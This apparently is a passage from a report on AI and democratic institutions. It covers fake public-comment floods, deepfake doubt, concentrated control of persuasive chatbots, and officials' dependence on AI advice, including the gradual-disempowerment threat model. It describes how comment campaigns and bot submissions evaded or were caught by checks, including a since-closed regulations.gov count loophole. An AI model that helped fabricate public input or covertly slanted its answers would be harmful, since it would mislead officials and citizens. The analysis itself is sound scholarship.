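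The most serious real case they mention is from Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped to spur a failed military coup. The people making the allegation didn't need to use AI or be especially persuasive. People can doubt a video simply because they know good fakes are possible, so better video generation can increase doubt even if nobody publishes a fake.

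### Floods of fake public input

Agencies and legislators ask the public for its views, and anyone can answer. If someone sends thousands of messages under other people's names, officials may mistake them for public opinion and change a decision. Or they may notice the fakes and start ignoring real messages, which also damages the institution.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by large broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, and about 7.7 million apparently came from one college student who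 opposed it.

The manipulation did not require a language model. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner point out in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that it was easy to detect, because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. Even so, the attorney general's report came out more than three years after the repeal.

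Kreps and Kriner tested whether AI would make fake emails harder to spot. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails on six issues to about 7,200 American state legislators. Students had written some of the emails, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had written the rest after training on the students' letters. Legislators answered the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. The response rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy, while the gap was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. One legislator became suspicious because an email from "Rebecca Johnson" described its writer as a single father.

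GPT-3 was a weak model by current standards, so this kind of imitation takes little general capability. But an office can answer a letter without changing its plans or the legislator's vote. The students' emails also weren't ordinary letters from constituents, so the experiment shows that AI can replace the people who write advocacy letters, which mainly makes an old tactic cheaper. Kreps argues in The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds* that the tactic matters because earlier research found that letters and emails help set legislators' agendas.

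The most likely case of a flood of comments changing a decision is in Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

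It isn't clear how many of the emails were fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied, three of whom said they knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of all supposed senders who would say the same could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The board also had other reasons to vote no. According to the consultant who ran the campaign, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

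No one has shown that AI wrote them, either. CiviClick's chief executive denies it but confirms that other clients use the company's AI tools. It is also unclear whether AI was used in other recent cases. Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area disowned letters from a campaign run through a rival platform, Speak4. In 2026 the US Labor Department received more than 12,000 comments supporting riskier retirement investments, some in the names of dead people, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*. The comments followed five templates almost word for word, which suggests that whoever sent them did not use a language model.

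Until September 2026, people could inflate the number of comments on a proposed US federal rule without writing them. Anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the government's site for these comments, could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test in which they raised one total from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the real number was about 164,000.

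The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that bots submitted 90,835 of the 118,756 responses. Officials identified the fake responses because the data didn't fit the path a person takes through the form, and because many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. All but two of the fakes opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, whereas 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. If every valid respondent answered that question, counting the bots would have cut apparent support to about 19%.

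IBTimes UK calls the senders AI bots, but the government describes only automated programs. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) adds that researchers couldn't establish who organised the campaign. A language model would have removed the duplicate wording, but to hide the odd form data and shared internet addresses, the operator would also need software that fills in forms as a person does and many different addresses.

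A flood of messages can also sway an institution only if the institution cares how many it receives. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that US law doesn't require federal agencies to consider the number of comments, and that agencies concentrate on the substance of the arguments. A million copies of one opinion should therefore matter little to an agency that follows this approach. Elected boards and legislators are more exposed because they have reason to care how many voters are angry.

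More capable models could get round this by writing thousands of different, technically detailed comments that staff have to read. Companies bidding for government work already send agencies large numbers of AI-written responses, though without pretending to be the public. An adviser at the US Department of Transportation said in FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that requests which used to attract perhaps ten responses now attract 500, because "everybody puts it in a chatbot". This many responses can waste officials' time even if none of them is misleading.

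In August 2026 California's legislature passed a bill that would ban knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted an agency. Agencies would also not have to treat messages from AI as if people had sent them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). CiviClick supports the bill and says it already complies. A rule about AI does little to stop forged letters, because a template can produce them just as well. Checking senders' identities would work better but would make it harder for real people to take part.

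Flooding an institution with messages mainly requires the ability to produce many of them at low cost. General capability helps with disguising the messages and writing detailed arguments, but they only have to look as if many people sent them, even if their content persuades no one.

### Concentrated control of persuasive models

A company that runs a popular chatbot can decide which positions the chatbot defends, which it presents as fringe, and which campaigns may use it. If the chatbot changes its users' opinions and they hear little from other sources, the company gains political power that nobody voted for. The company could then use that power to discourage regulation or criticism of itself, which would make it less accountable.

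Reasonable evidence supports the early steps of the argument. Most Americans who ask chatbots about politics seem to use ChatGPT, xAI's instructions changed Grok's political answers for everyone at once, and deliberately slanted assistants shifted opinions in experiments. But nobody has shown that an owner moved a whole population's opinions in this way. Users have rival chatbots, newspapers and friends, and they noticed Grok's changes. The argument's weakest assumption is that a slant could be strong enough to matter, stay hidden and meet no opposition.

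A monopoly on persuasive skill would be hard to keep. Small models that anyone can download became much more persuasive after cheap training, so a company that refused to serve one political side couldn't stop that side from building its own persuasive model. That side would find it much harder to build an audience of hundreds of millions. Concentrating influence therefore depends on controlling a channel to a large audience, and whoever controlled it would need only a model of ordinary persuasive skill.

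Governments could also choose the positions that chatbots take. In July 2026 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some AI outputs as potentially deceptive under consumer protection law, citing "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Opponents call this unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026). A regulator could use this power to expose a hidden slant. But if it decided which answers count as accurate, it could also influence every major chatbot at once, a wider reach than any single company has.

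### Dependence on advice that officials can't check

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. If AI does more of this work, governments will need people less, and voting will have to restrain governments without the help of that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy and culture, and expect losses of influence in one area to speed up losses in the others.

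In a government office, this could begin with officials using AI to summarise documents to save time. They then ask it to draft rules and recommend decisions. Staff who once did this work leave or get out of practice, until nobody can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An official still signs each decision, but can't explain it to a court or the public.

The evidence so far covers only the beginning of this process. The US Defense Department told bidders for one contract that it might use AI to help review their proposals, but that its staff would make every final decision. An office that receives 500 documents instead of ten has good reason to let software read them first. When the British government analysed its vaping consultation, software grouped individuals' written answers by topic, and at least two officials reviewed each group alongside sample quotes. This review is a real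 check, but officials who read only samples can't notice misplaced answers they weren't shown.

The least certain step is the one from using AI to being unable to check it. Ministers already depend on economists and engineers whose work they can't fully evaluate. They manage by getting second opinions and by holding experts responsible for mistakes. Second opinions would be less useful if every department consulted the same few models, because the opinions would share the same errors. Courts are another check, and former federal officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that judges may overturn US rules made with AI. This gives agencies a reason to keep staff who understand the rules, at least while judges can assess the reasoning without AI.

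General capability matters most for dependence, since officials are unlikely to hand important work to a system that keeps making mistakes. Officials may accept a system's advice because it has usually been right and they have no time to check it, even if the system doesn't argue well or have any aim of its own.

### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people greatly overstate generative AI's effect on elections. Producing more false content doesn't make people read more of it, because there was already far more than anyone could read and most people choose familiar news sources. Making fakes more realistic adds little, because crude ones already satisfied those who wanted to believe them. Personalising messages also adds little, because good data on individuals is hard to get and tailoring has small effects. Any message also competes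 with the influence of voters' party loyalties, economic worries and friends.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider whether its source is competent and has a reason to lie. Mass propaganda therefore mostly fails when it contradicts what its audience believes. He cites research that found Nazi propaganda was most effective where antisemitism was already common. False beliefs also affect behaviour less than we might fear. Many people said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring, but almost none of them acted as if it were true.

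In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined actual uses of AI. About half of the 78 cases involved no attempt to deceive. For the rest, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, and found that a video editor or voice actor could have done it for a modest sum. They conclude that the amount of political misinformation is limited by demand, because people look for stories that support their side, and making such stories cheaper to produce doesn't change that. They have also argued that distributing false content and getting people to believe it were always harder than producing it.

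Much of the evidence about covert operations and AI-made advertising agrees with them. Operations that publish thousands of posts and reach hardly any readers are what we would expect if distribution limits influence. The experiments with AI persuaders are also partly consistent with Mercier's theory, because he expects people to respond to good arguments, and these models persuaded mainly by supplying evidence. It is harder to explain with his theory why participants could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, or why GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it lowered it.

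The sceptics' case is much weaker against threats that don't involve persuading voters. Someone can flood an agency with comments without any public demand for them, because the agency has promised to accept whatever arrives. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, so distribution isn't a constraint. Careful people can also be hard to inform. Someone who is suspicious of every recording will reject some fakes, but also some real evidence of corruption, which benefits only the corrupt politician.

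### Slow effects and daily contact

Studies of a single election can't detect a slow loss of trust. Suppose AI lowered trust in courts by half a point a year on a 100-point scale (an invented figure). The loss would reach 5 points after ten years, but only about 0.1 points after three months. By the standard calculation used earlier, detecting the three-month effect would take hundreds of thousands of participants per group. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, since people who don't use AI still live among people who do.

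Daily contact raises a different problem, because someone who uses the same assistant every day may get a new nudge before the last one has faded. If the nudges are equal and simply add up, the total settles at

lasting shift = shift per day ÷ share of the total that fades each day

If a slant shifted opinion by 0.1 points a day and 2% of the accumulated shift faded each day (these numbers are again invented), the total would level off at 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 points and get close to that within about six months. An experiment that measured one day's use would almost certainly miss this effect. The total would be much smaller if people stopped responding to a slant they had heard many times, and no one has measured this over months of ordinary use.

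These replies show gaps in the sceptics' evidence, but they aren't evidence of harm. Many people distrusted the media before chatbots were popular, so a further decline in trust wouldn't by itself show that AI was a cause. Chatbots could even increase trust, since they usually defend well-established facts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. It described real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not widespread, and said it could increase as models improve. The comparison with human writing is now out of date, because AI has since beaten champion debaters in text conversations, but the judgment about real-world use still fits the evidence from covert operations. The report also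 cited early signs that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept its output without enough scrutiny.

A long experiment could test part of the disagreement. Researchers could recruit a large group of people who rarely use chatbots, give a random half of them free access for a year, and ask everyone at intervals how far they trust courts, newspapers and vote counts. They could also show everyone real and fake evidence of wrongdoing, to see whether the people given access had become better at telling real from fake or had just started doubting all of it.
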